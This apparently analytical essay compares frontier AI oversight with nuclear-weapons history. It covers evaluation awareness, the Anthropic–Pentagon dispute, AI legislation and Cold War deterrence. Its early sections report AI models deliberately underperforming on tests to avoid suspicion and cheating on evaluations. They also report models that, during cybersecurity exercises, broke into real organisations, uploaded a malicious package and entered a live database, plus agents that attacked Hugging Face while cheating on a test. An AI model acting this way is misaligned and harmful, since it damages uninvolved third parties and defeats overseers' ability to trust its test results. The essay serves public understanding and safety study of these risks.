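The researchers first tried the method on models they had deliberately trained to please a grader, a user or OpenAI's leaders, and it usually identified whom each model was trained to please. It was least reliable for the model trained to please users, which appeared to favour the grader slightly on three of four evaluations. The method is promising because it works without having to fool the model about whether it is being tested, but it is laborious because each comparison requires training two new copies.

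### Abilities that outgrow the test

Good behaviour is hard to measure when a model does whatever its grader will score highly. Ability should be easier to measure, since a model cannot solve a hard problem by pretending, but it can still deliberately underperform. METR (2026) warned early in the year that capable models may moderate their performance on evaluations. Højmark and colleagues cite a case from Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos, in which a model obtained the correct answers without permission and then submitted a deliberately worse solution, because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". Models can also cheat to look better. When METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol before its release, it detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same setup.

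Even an honest model can be too capable for a test to measure accurately. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task it completes half the time, based on how long the task takes a skilled person. METR (2026) acknowledged in January that even its newly enlarged task set had relatively few tasks that the latest models could not do. When a model solves nearly everything, the estimate depends on a handful of very long tasks. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) gives the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 as about 12 hours, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Such estimates are also more sensitive to the choice of statistical method. When METR (2026) corrected one modelling mistake, its estimates for recent models fell by up to 20 per cent, and those for older models changed less.

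METR has since added much harder tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) concludes that the abilities models need for AI research are also getting harder to measure. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's original plot showed time horizons doubling every four months, and that some abilities are still growing exponentially. The trend is more certain than any one model's score. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty about how long people take over each task. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version of the analysis, but a systematic error in the human times could raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3.

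These figures come from tasks whose answers a computer can check, and much valuable work can't be checked this way. METR also asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the results useful, Newsroom America reports. Models are improving at this design task too, with Claude Opus 5.5 rated "borderline above the bar" and models a year earlier clearly below it. Such grades depend on the opinions of a few experts, and Matt Putz of METR expects trends in such work to remain hard to establish.

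In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) thinks the checkable tasks are seriously misleading. Naam compared time horizons estimated from benchmark scores with figures OpenAI and Google published on work inside their own companies. For tasks that models complete 80 per cent of the time, the benchmark estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam extrapolated these estimates from other benchmarks, so the ratios are not a direct check on METR's measurements. But OpenAI has reported that its models do worse on tasks from its employees than on METR's original tasks.

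This repeats the dispute over missile accuracy, and nobody is suggesting that the model is deceiving anyone. Tidy tasks with clear answers are an imperfect test of how a model will handle messy work, just as flights across the Pacific were an imperfect test of how a missile would fly over the Arctic. But the missile at least stayed the same while engineers argued about it. Nearly ten months passed between METR's remark in January and its update with harder tasks in November. If time horizons doubled every four months, they would have grown more than fivefold in that time.

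### Four exercises that reached the real internet

Four incidents at Anthropic show what can happen when a model misjudges whether its surroundings are real. In cybersecurity exercises built by an outside partner, each model had to break into a fictional company's computers and retrieve a piece of secret information. The instructions said the models had no internet access, but the partner's test environment was connected to the internet, and the models broke into the systems of real organisations.

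Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed three of the cases in July. Anthropic first thought the models had attacked real targets because they believed the targets were part of the simulation. In September, after finding a fourth case and searching 481 million transcripts for others, Anthropic withdrew that explanation. It now thinks the models were biased towards concluding that the internet was simulated, and that Anthropic should not have relied so heavily on what the models wrote about their own beliefs.

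The case that worries Anthropic most involved Claude Mythos 5. The model found credentials that let it reach the internet and set out to upload a malicious package to PyPI, the public library from which most Python software is installed. It needed a phone number to register an email address, so it looked for cryptocurrency to pay for one, and eventually found a free email service that worked. Fifteen outside computers installed the package, probably all belonging to security companies that examine new software. One of the computers leaked its credentials, which the model used to enter the live database of the company that owned it.

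Mythos 5 repeatedly called the incident a simulation in its written reasoning. Anthropic then showed each piece of evidence from the incident separately to other copies of Mythos 5, which judged that 79 per cent of it came from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly made that judgement in about 1 per cent of its steps. It could recognise real systems but rarely did once it had committed to a plan.

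Anthropic also replayed the incident from just before the model committed to the upload, adding details that made the internet look more real. The share of replays in which the model said its target might be real rose from about 11 to 88 per cent, but it still went ahead in roughly 45 per cent of replays, about as often as before. When Anthropic stated outright in one added line that the computer was live on the public internet, the model never used its original route to upload the package, although in 22 per cent of replays it looked for a simulated way to do so.

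The hypothetical model in the example with 300 trials behaves well in tests and badly elsewhere. Mythos 5 was nearly the opposite: it stopped because it was certain that the target was real. A realistic test could therefore make such a model look safer than a crude test would. Claude Opus 4.7 identified its target as a real company but attacked anyway, on the assumption that the company was part of the exercise. An internal research model concluded that it was inside a copy of the entire internet and stopped when it discovered its mistake, but in most replays it carried on.

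Anthropic's tests before release had not revealed misbehaviour this serious. They had never included an exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and could not be solved using only the permitted targets. The tests were incomplete simply because nobody had thought of that situation. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a separate incident that did not depend on a faulty connection. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access, and the model took unauthorised actions online.

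Anthropic has since built the missing exercise. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80 per cent of runs, and two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, in about 30 per cent. The newer models did so only after stating, correctly, that their surroundings were simulated. Anthropic therefore hesitates to infer how they would behave in the real world, where the rate could be higher or lower. A more convincing test requires giving the model more freedom or imitating real systems more closely, and either change makes an accident during the test, like the one at Castle Bravo, more likely or more serious.

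### A takeover could not be repeated

These incidents were small enough to investigate. Anthropic notified the organisations affected, replayed the transcripts and changed its tests. After a successful takeover by a misaligned superintelligence, nobody would be able to investigate and respond in this way. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first researchers to argue that AI could cause human extinction, made this central to *AGI Ruin* (2022). People normally master a technology by failing, finding out why and trying again, but he argued that with a sufficiently powerful AI they would have to succeed on the first critical try.

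Testing weaker models does not entirely solve this, because a weak model cannot take over, even if it aims to. It may behave well because it has good aims or because it has no opportunity to do otherwise. Researchers would have no direct evidence of what a model does with a real opportunity to take over until a model had one. They could simulate the opportunity, but the model would have to believe it was real, and Anthropic's experiments show how hard it is even to establish what a model believes.

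The usual reply is that trouble will appear early and in milder forms. Anthropic's assessment partly supports this, since it describes the incidents as more severe cases of behaviour it had already reported rather than a new kind of misalignment. OpenAI's agents also gave a warning in June 2026, before the July attack on Hugging Face. A developer who takes such warnings seriously can correct a great deal before the stakes become extreme. People disagree about whether the last step, from a model that could not succeed to one that could, resembles the earlier steps closely enough. The late o3 checkpoint depended much more on its beliefs about the grader than the early one did, which suggests that behaviour can change considerably within a single training run.

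Nuclear strategists faced the same obstacle, because nobody could have learned from a general nuclear war in time to prevent it. But they knew which event they had to prevent, and that it would begin when somebody launched a weapon. AI developers may not know in advance which model is the first that could get out of control, so they may not realise which of their tests is the critical one.

### When a test leads a company to stop

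Tests of AI can still be useful. In September 2026 OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Reuters reported that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests. According to the Wall Street Journal, the problems included more deception and difficulty staying within authorised tasks. The model failed these tests despite any awareness it had of being tested, and OpenAI found the results convincing enough to act on.

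A failed test is much stronger evidence than a passed one. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that a new model is unsafe. A safe model always passes the test, and an unsafe one passes nine times out of ten because it usually detects that it is being tested. If the model fails, the developer knows that it is unsafe. If it passes, the chance that it is unsafe falls only from 20 per cent to about 18 per cent (0.18 / 0.98), which should hardly reassure anyone. The test is still worth running because it catches one unsafe model in ten.

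The value of a test also depends on what the company does after a failure. It can train the model until it passes, but Højmark and colleagues point out that this might only teach the model what graders reward in that kind of situation. One precaution is to keep some tests out of training. Anthropic did this with a new evaluation of biased reasoning, and Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 had the lowest rates of biased reasoning among the models it compared. It also found that adding more alignment exercises to training reduced biased reasoning on this test. This reduction is better evidence of real improvement than a higher score on familiar questions would be, though a capable model may still recognise that it is being tested.

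## Who controlled the bomb, and who controls the most capable AI?

OpenAI decided for itself that GPT-6.1 Astra was not safe enough to release. After 1946 no American company could have made such a decision about a nuclear weapon, because Congress had made the bomb federal property.

### Public ownership of the bomb

President Truman signed the Atomic Energy Act on 1 August 1946, and the following January a new civilian agency, the Atomic Energy Commission, took over the army's laboratories and factories. The Act made the commission the sole owner of fissile material (the uranium and plutonium that can sustain an explosive chain reaction) and of every plant that could produce it in quantity. Inventors could no longer patent devices that were useful only for weapons.

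The Act also made information about weapons and the production of fissile material secret unless the commission chose to release it. Lawyers later called such information "born secret". Most government information becomes secret only when an official classifies it, but under the Act a bomb design worked out by a physicist with no government job was secret from the start. Anyone who passed on such information in order to harm the United States could face the death penalty. In 1979 a judge stopped a magazine, *The Progressive*, from printing an article on how the hydrogen bomb works. The government dropped the case six months later, after others had published similar information, so no higher court decided whether the rule was constitutional.

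Only the president could order the use of a nuclear weapon. The day after the attack on Nagasaki, Truman told the military not to drop another atomic bomb without his express approval. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 kept weapons in the custody of the Atomic Energy Commission until the president ordered their transfer to the armed forces. A president can still order a nuclear attack without the consent of Congress, the courts or the cabinet.

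In practice, presidents had looser control than this suggests. The armed forces took over most of the weapons during the 1950s, and President Eisenhower authorised some senior commanders in advance to use them in an emergency if they could not reach him. Until engineers fitted coded locks called permissive action links in the 1960s, the weapons had no such locks to stop an officer who ignored the president.

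Private companies also did much of the work. DuPont built the plutonium plant at Hanford, in Washington State, and ran it for a fee of one dollar until General Electric replaced it in 1946. Union Carbide enriched uranium at Oak Ridge in Tennessee, and a subsidiary of the telephone company AT&T managed Sandia from 1949. These companies could decline the work, but they did not own the plants or the plutonium and had no say in how the government used it.

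In 1954 Congress passed a new Atomic Energy Act that let companies own and run nuclear reactors under a government licence. The government owned the fuel until 1964 and kept its monopoly on weapons. Congress could open nuclear power to business because a power station and a warhead are different objects, even though a reactor can make plutonium for bombs. AI is harder to divide this way because the same model can write software for a bank and look for weaknesses in an enemy's network.

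RAND was private too, and it owned no weapons, but its main client was the Air Force, which did. In the early 1950s Wohlstetter's team found that a surprise attack could destroy American bombers at their overseas bases. By the end of 1953 the Air Force had accepted much of the team's advice and planned to keep the bombers at home, using foreign bases mainly to refuel them. A few civilians could change how the whole force operated because they had to persuade only one organisation.

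### Companies that warn about their own products

Companies known as frontier developers train the most capable AI models. They raise money from investors and decide what to build and when to release it. They sell access to the public, and the government is one of their many customers.

AI companies also employ many of the people who warn about the technology. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed the 2023 statement on extinction, and in January 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published a long essay on dangers that include AI surveillance and autonomous weapons. Researchers at these companies can act more directly than a RAND analyst could, since their tests can stop a release. But their salaries come from selling the product, so outsiders may suspect that both their warnings and their reassurances serve the company. RAND's analysts had a similar problem,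 because the Air Force funded them and had its own views on how many bombers the country needed.

### A launch order and a product release

In *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, Rebecca Gibbons (2026) compares the heads of these companies with a president who can launch nuclear weapons alone. In Gibbons's account, executives such as Amodei and OpenAI's Sam Altman cannot kill huge numbers of people within half an hour, but each can decide to release a model that might eventually harm millions if others misuse it, for example to develop a biological weapon or attack a power grid. Gibbons finds the analogy useful because it draws attention to the danger of giving one person so much responsibility. In the nuclear case, members of Congress have proposed limits on a president's power to use nuclear weapons first, and polls show that most Americans are uncomfortable with the president's sole authority.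 Some other nuclear states require more than one person to agree to a launch.

Launching nuclear weapons and releasing an AI model both require the consent of very few people, but the reasons for letting one person decide are much weaker for AI. The United States gave the president sole authority to launch partly because missiles could arrive within half an hour, which might be too little time for a committee to decide. A company usually tests a model for weeks or months before release. Outside review would delay the release and might lose the company customers, but it would not leave the country defenceless.

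A release is also easier to reverse than a launch if the model runs only on the company's own computers. If the company publishes the weights, anyone can keep a copy, and the company can no longer withdraw the model.

Gibbons's focus on release leaves out what can happen before a model is released. Nearly all the agents in the July attack on Hugging Face were copies of a model that OpenAI had never released. If a model is misaligned, the decision most like a launch order may be to train it, or to let thousands of copies work inside the company, and a chief executive may not realise at the time that the decision is important.

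### Anthropic against the Pentagon

In 2026 Anthropic and the Pentagon fought over whether a company may restrict how the armed forces use its model. *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the US District Court for the Northern District of California, sets out undisputed facts. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude, Anthropic's model, since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon signed an agreement worth up to $200 million. The terms of use prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Anthropic could not enforce these limits technically or see directly how the Pentagon used the model.

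In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses" of Claude. The company dropped most of its restrictions but kept those on autonomous killing and surveillance. Amodei argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous killing, where a mistake could be grave, and that existing surveillance law had not anticipated what AI makes possible. On 24 February 2026 Pete Hegseth, who heads the Pentagon, gave Anthropic until five o'clock on 27 February to agree. Otherwise he would designate the company a supply chain risk, which would treat it as a danger to national security and shut it out of defence work. Alternatively, he might treat it as essential to national security and use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without restrictions.

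Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced that defence contractors could not do business with it, even on work unrelated to the military. The company sued on 9 March in two courts, because the Pentagon had relied on two statutes, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

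The courts have disagreed. In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic on 27 August on nearly all its claims. She found that the government had unlawfully punished the company for criticising it and denied the company a fair process. The government had originally relied on the claim that Anthropic could interfere with Claude through a back door after delivery. By the time of the ruling, it had dropped that claim and conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model.

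On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the parallel designation by two votes to one. ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026) reports that the majority thought Claude's restrictions and the unresolved contract dispute could make it unreliable in military operations. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented because she did not think the law covered a contractor that openly enforced its own terms.

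The two judges in the majority had already raised AI's unpredictability at the hearing in May, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Neomi Rao called the model "a fundamental black box". The difficulty of explaining what a neural network will do has therefore become a legal reason to distrust its supplier. But other companies' models are equally hard to explain, so this cannot justify excluding only Anthropic.

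Joel Thayer makes the best case for the Pentagon in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026). Thayer argues that a supplier that reserves control over lawful military uses creates uncertainty for commanders who depend on it. That uncertainty would be a good reason to choose another supplier, which Judge Lin accepted the Pentagon was free to do, but it does little to justify forbidding a contractor from using Claude in its accounts department.

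Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case. Morse (2026) wrote on 20 November, in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, that the court would probably agree, because it had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. The court had not yet decided. The designation that Judge Lin struck down remains void, but the one before the appeals court is still in effect.

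Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*, reports that the Pentagon had moved about 90 per cent of its classified AI work to other suppliers by September, without waiting for the outcome. A presidential memo in June had also required suppliers to get the government's approval before disabling, degrading or modifying a model that the armed forces depend on.

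The memo protects soldiers from a company that changes its mind during a battle, but it could also hinder safety. A developer that discovered a hidden flaw in a military model, or signs that the model was misaligned, would need official permission before correcting it or switching it off. This slows down the simplest defence against a dangerous AI system in the setting where a failure might do the most harm.

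### Would a state tolerate a private bomb?

Ben Thompson, who writes the technology newsletter Stratechery, thought Anthropic should have expected the government's reaction. In the central passage of his argument, quoted in Gruber (2026), Thompson says that international law ultimately depends on power, and that some weapons are strong enough to limit what the United States can do, which is why it can bomb Iran but not North Korea. He argues that if AI becomes as powerful as nuclear weapons, as Amodei expects, then Anthropic is building a base of power that could rival the American military. He concludes that unless the company accepts a subordinate position, the government will destroy it or remove Amodei.

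According to TBPN Digest's *Ben Thompson* (2026), Thompson meant this to describe how governments behave, not to endorse the Pentagon's conduct. But he also makes an argument about legitimacy, which is that voters elect the government but not Anthropic's management. Noahpinion's *If AI is a weapon, why don't we regulate it like one?* takes up this argument.

Robert Wiblin (2026), who hosts a podcast on reducing large-scale risks, replies that Thompson may be right about how powerful governments behave, but that this does not make their behavior right or acceptable. Wiblin also doubts that fear of a private superweapon explains what the government did. A government with that fear would have regulated the whole industry, worried about theft of the technology and asked Congress for new powers. Instead, the government punished one company while offering contracts to its competitors. Judge Lin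 found that the Pentagon kept negotiating with Anthropic immediately after declaring it a risk, which supports Wiblin's doubt.

Wiblin also answers the charge that Anthropic was being undemocratic. Palmer Luckey, founder of the weapons company Anduril, had objected that even a simple term, such as a ban on targeting civilians, would give a supplier some say over who counts as a civilian. Wiblin accepts this as a reason to choose a different supplier, but argues that a democracy normally allows people to turn down work they think immoral. He also cites a poll in which Americans were nearly twice as likely to support AI companies' restrictions on military use as to oppose them.

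Dean Ball, who had helped write the Trump administration's AI policy, reached a similar conclusion from a conservative position. In his essay *Clawed* (2026), he argued that the government was entitled to cancel the contract, but that trying to ruin a company for refusing the government's terms was an attack on private property. Ball and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel joined a brief in support of Anthropic, according to the court docket published by the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse.

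Patel challenged the nuclear comparison in an episode that StationLM's *Dwarkesh Podcast* summarises. A nuclear bomb is little more than a weapon, whereas AI is a general industrial capability, more like industrialisation than any single invention. Factories made the tanks and explosives of two world wars, but free countries restricted particular weapons and harmful uses without concluding that the state could dictate terms to every manufacturer. Patel also named Petrov as an example of useful insubordination, though the example is imperfect because Petrov did not disobey an order to fire. But an AI system that carried out every lawful instruction would remove the chance that somebody in his position would hesitate.

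Patel's reply does not entirely refute Thompson, who could say that a technology with thousands of uses gives its owner more power than a bomb does. But the United States has treated technologies with many uses differently from the bomb. In 1946 Truman signed the law that took the atomic bomb into public ownership, and the government did not have to destroy DuPont or General Electric to do it. In April 1952, during the Korean War, he ordered his government to take over the country's steel mills because a strike threatened the supply of weapons. The Supreme Court ruled six to three that he had no power to do this without authority from Congress.

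The choice Thompson describes, between a company's submission and its destruction, therefore leaves out how the United States dealt with the bomb. Congress debated control of the bomb for months, passed a statute and offered compensation for what it took. Gruber, who thinks elected leaders rather than executives should set defence policy, complains that Congress has been absent from the dispute over AI.

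### How far the state has moved in

The Trump administration first tried a light form of supervision. According to Axios' *AI+ Government* (2026), the president was due to sign an order on AI and cybersecurity on 21 May 2026, but called off the signing after a senior adviser and some technology executives objected hours beforehand. A version of the order followed in June. CNAS's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) describes a plan for companies to voluntarily let officials examine advanced models for national security risks 30 days before public release.

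On 12 June the government showed that it could also compel a company. It ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals, including the company's own foreign employees, from two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). To be sure of complying, Anthropic disabled the models for everyone. It understood that officials were worried about a way around Fable 5's safeguards, but objected that the demonstration it had seen revealed only minor flaws that other public models could also find. Moon (2026) reported in *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* that officials allowed the models back from 1 July.

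The government owned no part of these models, yet it used its export powers to take them off the market in an evening. Export rules give officials considerable control over a product already on sale, but little say over which models a company trains or what it does with them internally.

State legislatures have passed laws on frontier AI, while federal bills are still proposals. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) and Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describe the state laws, and Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) compares the three main federal proposals.

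| Measure | Status in early December 2026 | Main provisions |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Published safety frameworks, protection for whistleblowers, incident reports within 15 days |
| New York, RAISE Act | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Published frameworks and incident reports within 72 hours, for developers with annual revenue above $500 million; fines of up to $1 million for a first violation |
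| Illinois, SB 315 | Signed in July 2026, takes effect at the start of 2027 | Similar duties, with annual independent audits from 2028 |
| FRONTIER Act | Proposal in Congress | Federal evaluations and power to block dangerous models, but no binding safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Proposal in Congress | Government approval before the release of an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft in Congress | Government evaluators inside companies, liability for a model's unintended actions against third parties, possible limits on how fast capabilities grow |

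All three federal proposals would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws. They resemble the 1954 Act more than the 1946 Act, because companies would keep their models and work under supervision. The state laws mostly require disclosure, but even that is more than the public got from the Atomic Energy Commission, which decided for itself which of its accidents to reveal.

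Courts offer another route. *California sues OpenAI* (2026), in the Los Angeles Times, reports that the state sued on 16 November, alleging that the July attack on Hugging Face was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. People harmed by the government's nuclear programme found it much harder to win such cases. In 1984 a federal judge ruled that the government owed damages to ten people who had developed cancer, or lost relatives to it, after living downwind of the Nevada test site. An appeals court reversed the decision in 1987 because the law protected officials' policy choices about the tests from such claims. A private developer has no such protection. But a lawsuit comes after the harm, and no award could repair an existential catastrophe.

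Some politicians want the public to own part of the industry. Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed a one-time 50 per cent tax on OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, which the companies would pay in their own stock. R&D World reports that Trump, when asked about the plan, said his voters' economic views and Sanders's "aren't that far apart". The researcher Gary Marcus objects that nobody abroad would trust an AI company partly owned by the American government.

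Sanders's plan is mainly about sharing wealth, but it would create a conflict of interest that the nationalisation of 1946 did not. The Atomic Energy Commission did not sell bombs, so it had no revenue to lose by withholding one. A government that owned half of OpenAI would profit from each successful release and would also have to decide whether the release was safe. The commission had a milder form of this conflict after 1954, when it both promoted and regulated nuclear power, and Congress split it up in 1974 for that reason.

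In 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to reach advanced AI first. But the programme would have given long-term contracts and funding to private AI companies, so they would have kept control of what they built.

### What private control changes for strategy

Schelling and Kahn analysed a contest between two governments, each in control of its own weapons. Private companies make the AI contest different even when nobody intends harm.

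AI companies face commercial pressure that the governments controlling the bomb did not. When Anthropic's representatives met Hegseth in February, he told them that the Pentagon had many other suppliers who had never raised concerns like Anthropic's. Anthropic lost customers by refusing, and its refusal may have changed little about what the armed forces can do. A company that delays a model for safety reasons also risks losing customers to competitors. Companies sometimes accept that loss, as OpenAI did when it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. Cold War governments had other pressures, such as the rivalry between the Air Force and the Navy over funding for nuclear weapons, but the Air Force could postpone a bomber without going bankrupt.

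No single person can decide to hold back on behalf of every AI company. Suppose five companies can each build a dangerous model, and each has a 90 per cent chance of correctly deciding not to release it. If they decide independently, the chance that all five hold back is 0.9⁵, or about 59 per cent. A single decision-maker who is just as careful would hold back 90 per cent of the time. In practice, the companies do not decide independently, because they read the same research and may share its mistakes. They also watch one another, and a release by one makes the others more likely to follow.

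This also limits what a president can promise. During the Cuban Missile Crisis, Kennedy secretly assured Khrushchev that American missiles would leave Turkey, and he could keep that promise because the armed forces obeyed him. A president who promised China that American companies would stop training more powerful models would need those companies to comply. Until Congress passes a law like the MONITOR or SAFE AI proposals, the president would have to rely on persuasion, or on emergency powers that the courts might block, as they blocked Truman's seizure of the steel mills.

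Foreign governments may also be unable to tell a company's action from a state's. If the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face had broken into a Chinese company instead, Chinese officials would have had to decide whether the US government had ordered the attack. They could have pointed out that American agencies use models from the same companies, and that the president forbids suppliers to alter some of those models without the government's permission. They might not have believed the true explanation, that the agents were trying to cheat on a test.

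Similar confusion occurred with nuclear weapons, even though governments owned them. On 27 October 1962, at the height of the Cuban missile crisis, an American U-2 spy plane strayed into Soviet airspace. Khrushchev complained to Kennedy the next day that Soviet forces could easily have mistaken it for a nuclear bomber. But he knew whose plane it was and whom to write to. If a company's AI agents carried out an attack, a foreign leader might write to a president who had learned of it from the news.

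Private ownership gives rivals some information that Soviet analysts did not have. Anyone in Beijing can read the court filings in which Anthropic and the Pentagon accuse each other, and these are good evidence that the company does not simply do what the government wants. The same filings show that officials were discussing work with Anthropic on Mythos in sensitive areas while they called the company a threat to national security, so a suspicious reader could also conclude that the quarrel matters less than the cooperation.

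## What made nuclear deterrence stable, and how stable was it?

By the mid-1950s the United States and the Soviet Union both had hydrogen bombs, and many people concluded that neither would dare start a war. J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the wartime laboratory at Los Alamos, compared the two countries to two scorpions in a bottle, each able to kill the other only at the risk of its own life. On this view, a government could deter an attack simply by owning a few bombs. Analysts at RAND argued that owning a few bombs was not enough, and their account of what else deterrence required became central to American nuclear strategy.

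### Why owning the bomb was not enough

A first strike might destroy the other side's weapons before they could be used. The journalist Richard Rovere had written that a Soviet attack would be madness even if the Soviet Union had ten thousand missiles and the United States had only ten hydrogen bombs and ten obsolete bombers. Rovere assumed that the ten bombs would reach their targets. Wohlstetter calculated that even if these bombers stood at ten separate places in extremely strong shelters, each would have about a one-in-a-million chance of surviving the attack directed at it.

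A government therefore had to count the weapons it would have left after an attack. It needed a second-strike capability, which is the ability to retaliate with devastating force after absorbing a surprise nuclear attack. Wohlstetter listed six hurdles that a retaliating force had to clear:

- operate for years in peacetime at an affordable cost, without too many accidents or false alarms;
- survive the enemy's attack;
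- make the decision to retaliate and get the order through;
- reach enemy territory with enough fuel;
- get past the enemy's fighters and anti-aircraft missiles;
- destroy the target despite shelters, dispersal or evacuation.

Losses compound from one hurdle to the next. If 80 per cent of the bombers reaching each of the five wartime hurdles cleared it, about a third of the force (0.8⁵) would destroy its targets. An enemy who learned to stop nine bombers in ten at one hurdle would cut that to about 4 per cent. Wohlstetter expected a sensible enemy to look for the weakest point. He complained that Western planners preferred to imagine Soviet bombers crossing the Arctic in a mass, through the American radar line, perhaps after days of visible preparation.

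No weapon did well at every hurdle. Polaris submarines were hard to find, but they were also hard to reach with orders, and their small warheads would do little against good shelters. Bombers were safe in the air but spent only about 4 per cent of their time there, although many people believed a third of them were always aloft. Spreading them over more bases cost more than the Soviet Union would have to spend to aim another missile at each base. A squadron of heavy bombers with its tankers cost perhaps half a billion dollars over five years, while a missile that might destroy it cost about $16 million. Even after allowing for missiles that failed or missed, the attacker's cost advantage was about ten to one.

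Wohlstetter thought Soviet leaders might attack even if they did not want a war, because waiting could seem riskier than attacking if they were losing a smaller war, facing a revolt in Eastern Europe or expecting an American attack. He also pointed out that the Soviet Union had recovered from the Second World War despite losing more than 20 million people, so its leaders might accept a retaliation that killed fewer.

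McGeorge Bundy, who had been Kennedy's national security adviser, argued in 1969 that any real political leader would regard a decision that brought even one hydrogen bomb on one of his own cities as a catastrophic blunder. If he was right, a handful of surviving weapons could deter an attack, and the balance was much less delicate than Wohlstetter believed. The Soviet losses in the Second World War are weak evidence for Wohlstetter, because Stalin did not choose to suffer them. But Bundy may have been wrong about the Politburo, which he knew less well than he knew American presidents.

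### Attacking out of fear

In *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, Schelling (1958) studied how two governments that both prefer peace could still end up at war. In the chapter version in *The Strategy of Conflict*, Schelling (1980) illustrates the problem with a householder who takes a gun downstairs at night and meets an armed burglar. Both would like the burglar to leave quietly, but each may shoot because he thinks the other is about to, or because he thinks the other expects him to.

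Ellsberg (1960), in *The Crude Analysis of Strategic Choices*, offered a simple way to work out when such a fear becomes a reason to attack. Let peace count as zero. A government that strikes first loses *c*, because some of the enemy's weapons survive and hit back. If it waits and the enemy strikes first, it loses a larger amount, *d*. If it thinks the enemy will strike with probability *q*, waiting costs *q* × *d* on average. Striking first therefore pays when

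*q* × *d* > *c*, or *q* > *c* / *d*

Ellsberg called this threshold the "critical risk". If the enemy's forces are vulnerable, a first strike destroys most of them and *c* is small. With *c* = 20 and *d* = 100, a government gains by attacking if it thinks the enemy is more than 20 per cent likely to attack. If the enemy's forces can survive a first strike and *c* is 90, the government gains only if it thinks an enemy attack is more than 90 per cent likely.

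The model can also include Wohlstetter's point about the risks of waiting. If a government expects to lose *L* even without a nuclear war, the threshold becomes (*c* − *L*) / (*d* − *L*).

| Loss expected without a nuclear war | Threshold if the enemy's forces are vulnerable (*c* = 20) | Threshold if they can survive (*c* = 90) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 90% |
| 10 | 11% | 89% |
| 20 | 0% | 88% |

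A bad enough political crisis removes all reason for a state to hold back from attacking an opponent's vulnerable nuclear forces, but it has little effect on the incentive to attack forces that can survive a strike. This is the best argument for spending money on submarines and hardened silos.

Schelling asked whether each side's fear of attack would keep increasing the other's. He found that it would not if both governments calculated coolly and knew how likely the other was to attack by mistake or irrationally. For example, two governments might each be willing to strike first only if they put that likelihood above 20 per cent. If both put it at 15 per cent, they wait, and their fear doesn't grow because each knows the other will wait. If both put it at 25 per cent, each has a reason to strike and knows the other does too, so both attack.

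Fear can grow step by step, however, if people are nervous or their warning system is imperfect. Officers watching a radar screen may mistake seagulls for bombers or bombers for seagulls, and guarding against one error makes the other more likely. A frightened government will accept more false alarms, which makes it more likely to attack by mistake. Its rival then has more to fear and may accept more false alarms too.

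Whether this process stops depends on how strongly each side reacts. If each side's chance of a mistaken attack rises by half a percentage point for every one-point rise in the other's, a shock that adds 4 points to one side's chance will eventually raise it by about 5.3 points and the other side's by about 2.7. If each side matched the other point for point, the chances would never level off. Schelling called the first kind of system stable and the second explosive.

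Ellsberg used his model to criticise placing unprotected, slow-firing missiles in Europe. A surprise attack could easily destroy them, so they would add little to the damage the Soviet Union would suffer if it struck first. But they could do great damage if the United States struck first, so they would make waiting much more dangerous for the Soviet Union. If they raised *c* from 50 to 52 and *d* from 100 to 130, the Soviet threshold would fall from 50 to 40 per cent. Soviet leaders would also have more reason to expect an American attack, because the United States would gain more from attacking. Weapons that seemed to strengthen deterrence could thus make war more likely. The United States did put such missiles in Europe, including those Kennedy later promised to withdraw from Turkey.

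### What a stable balance required

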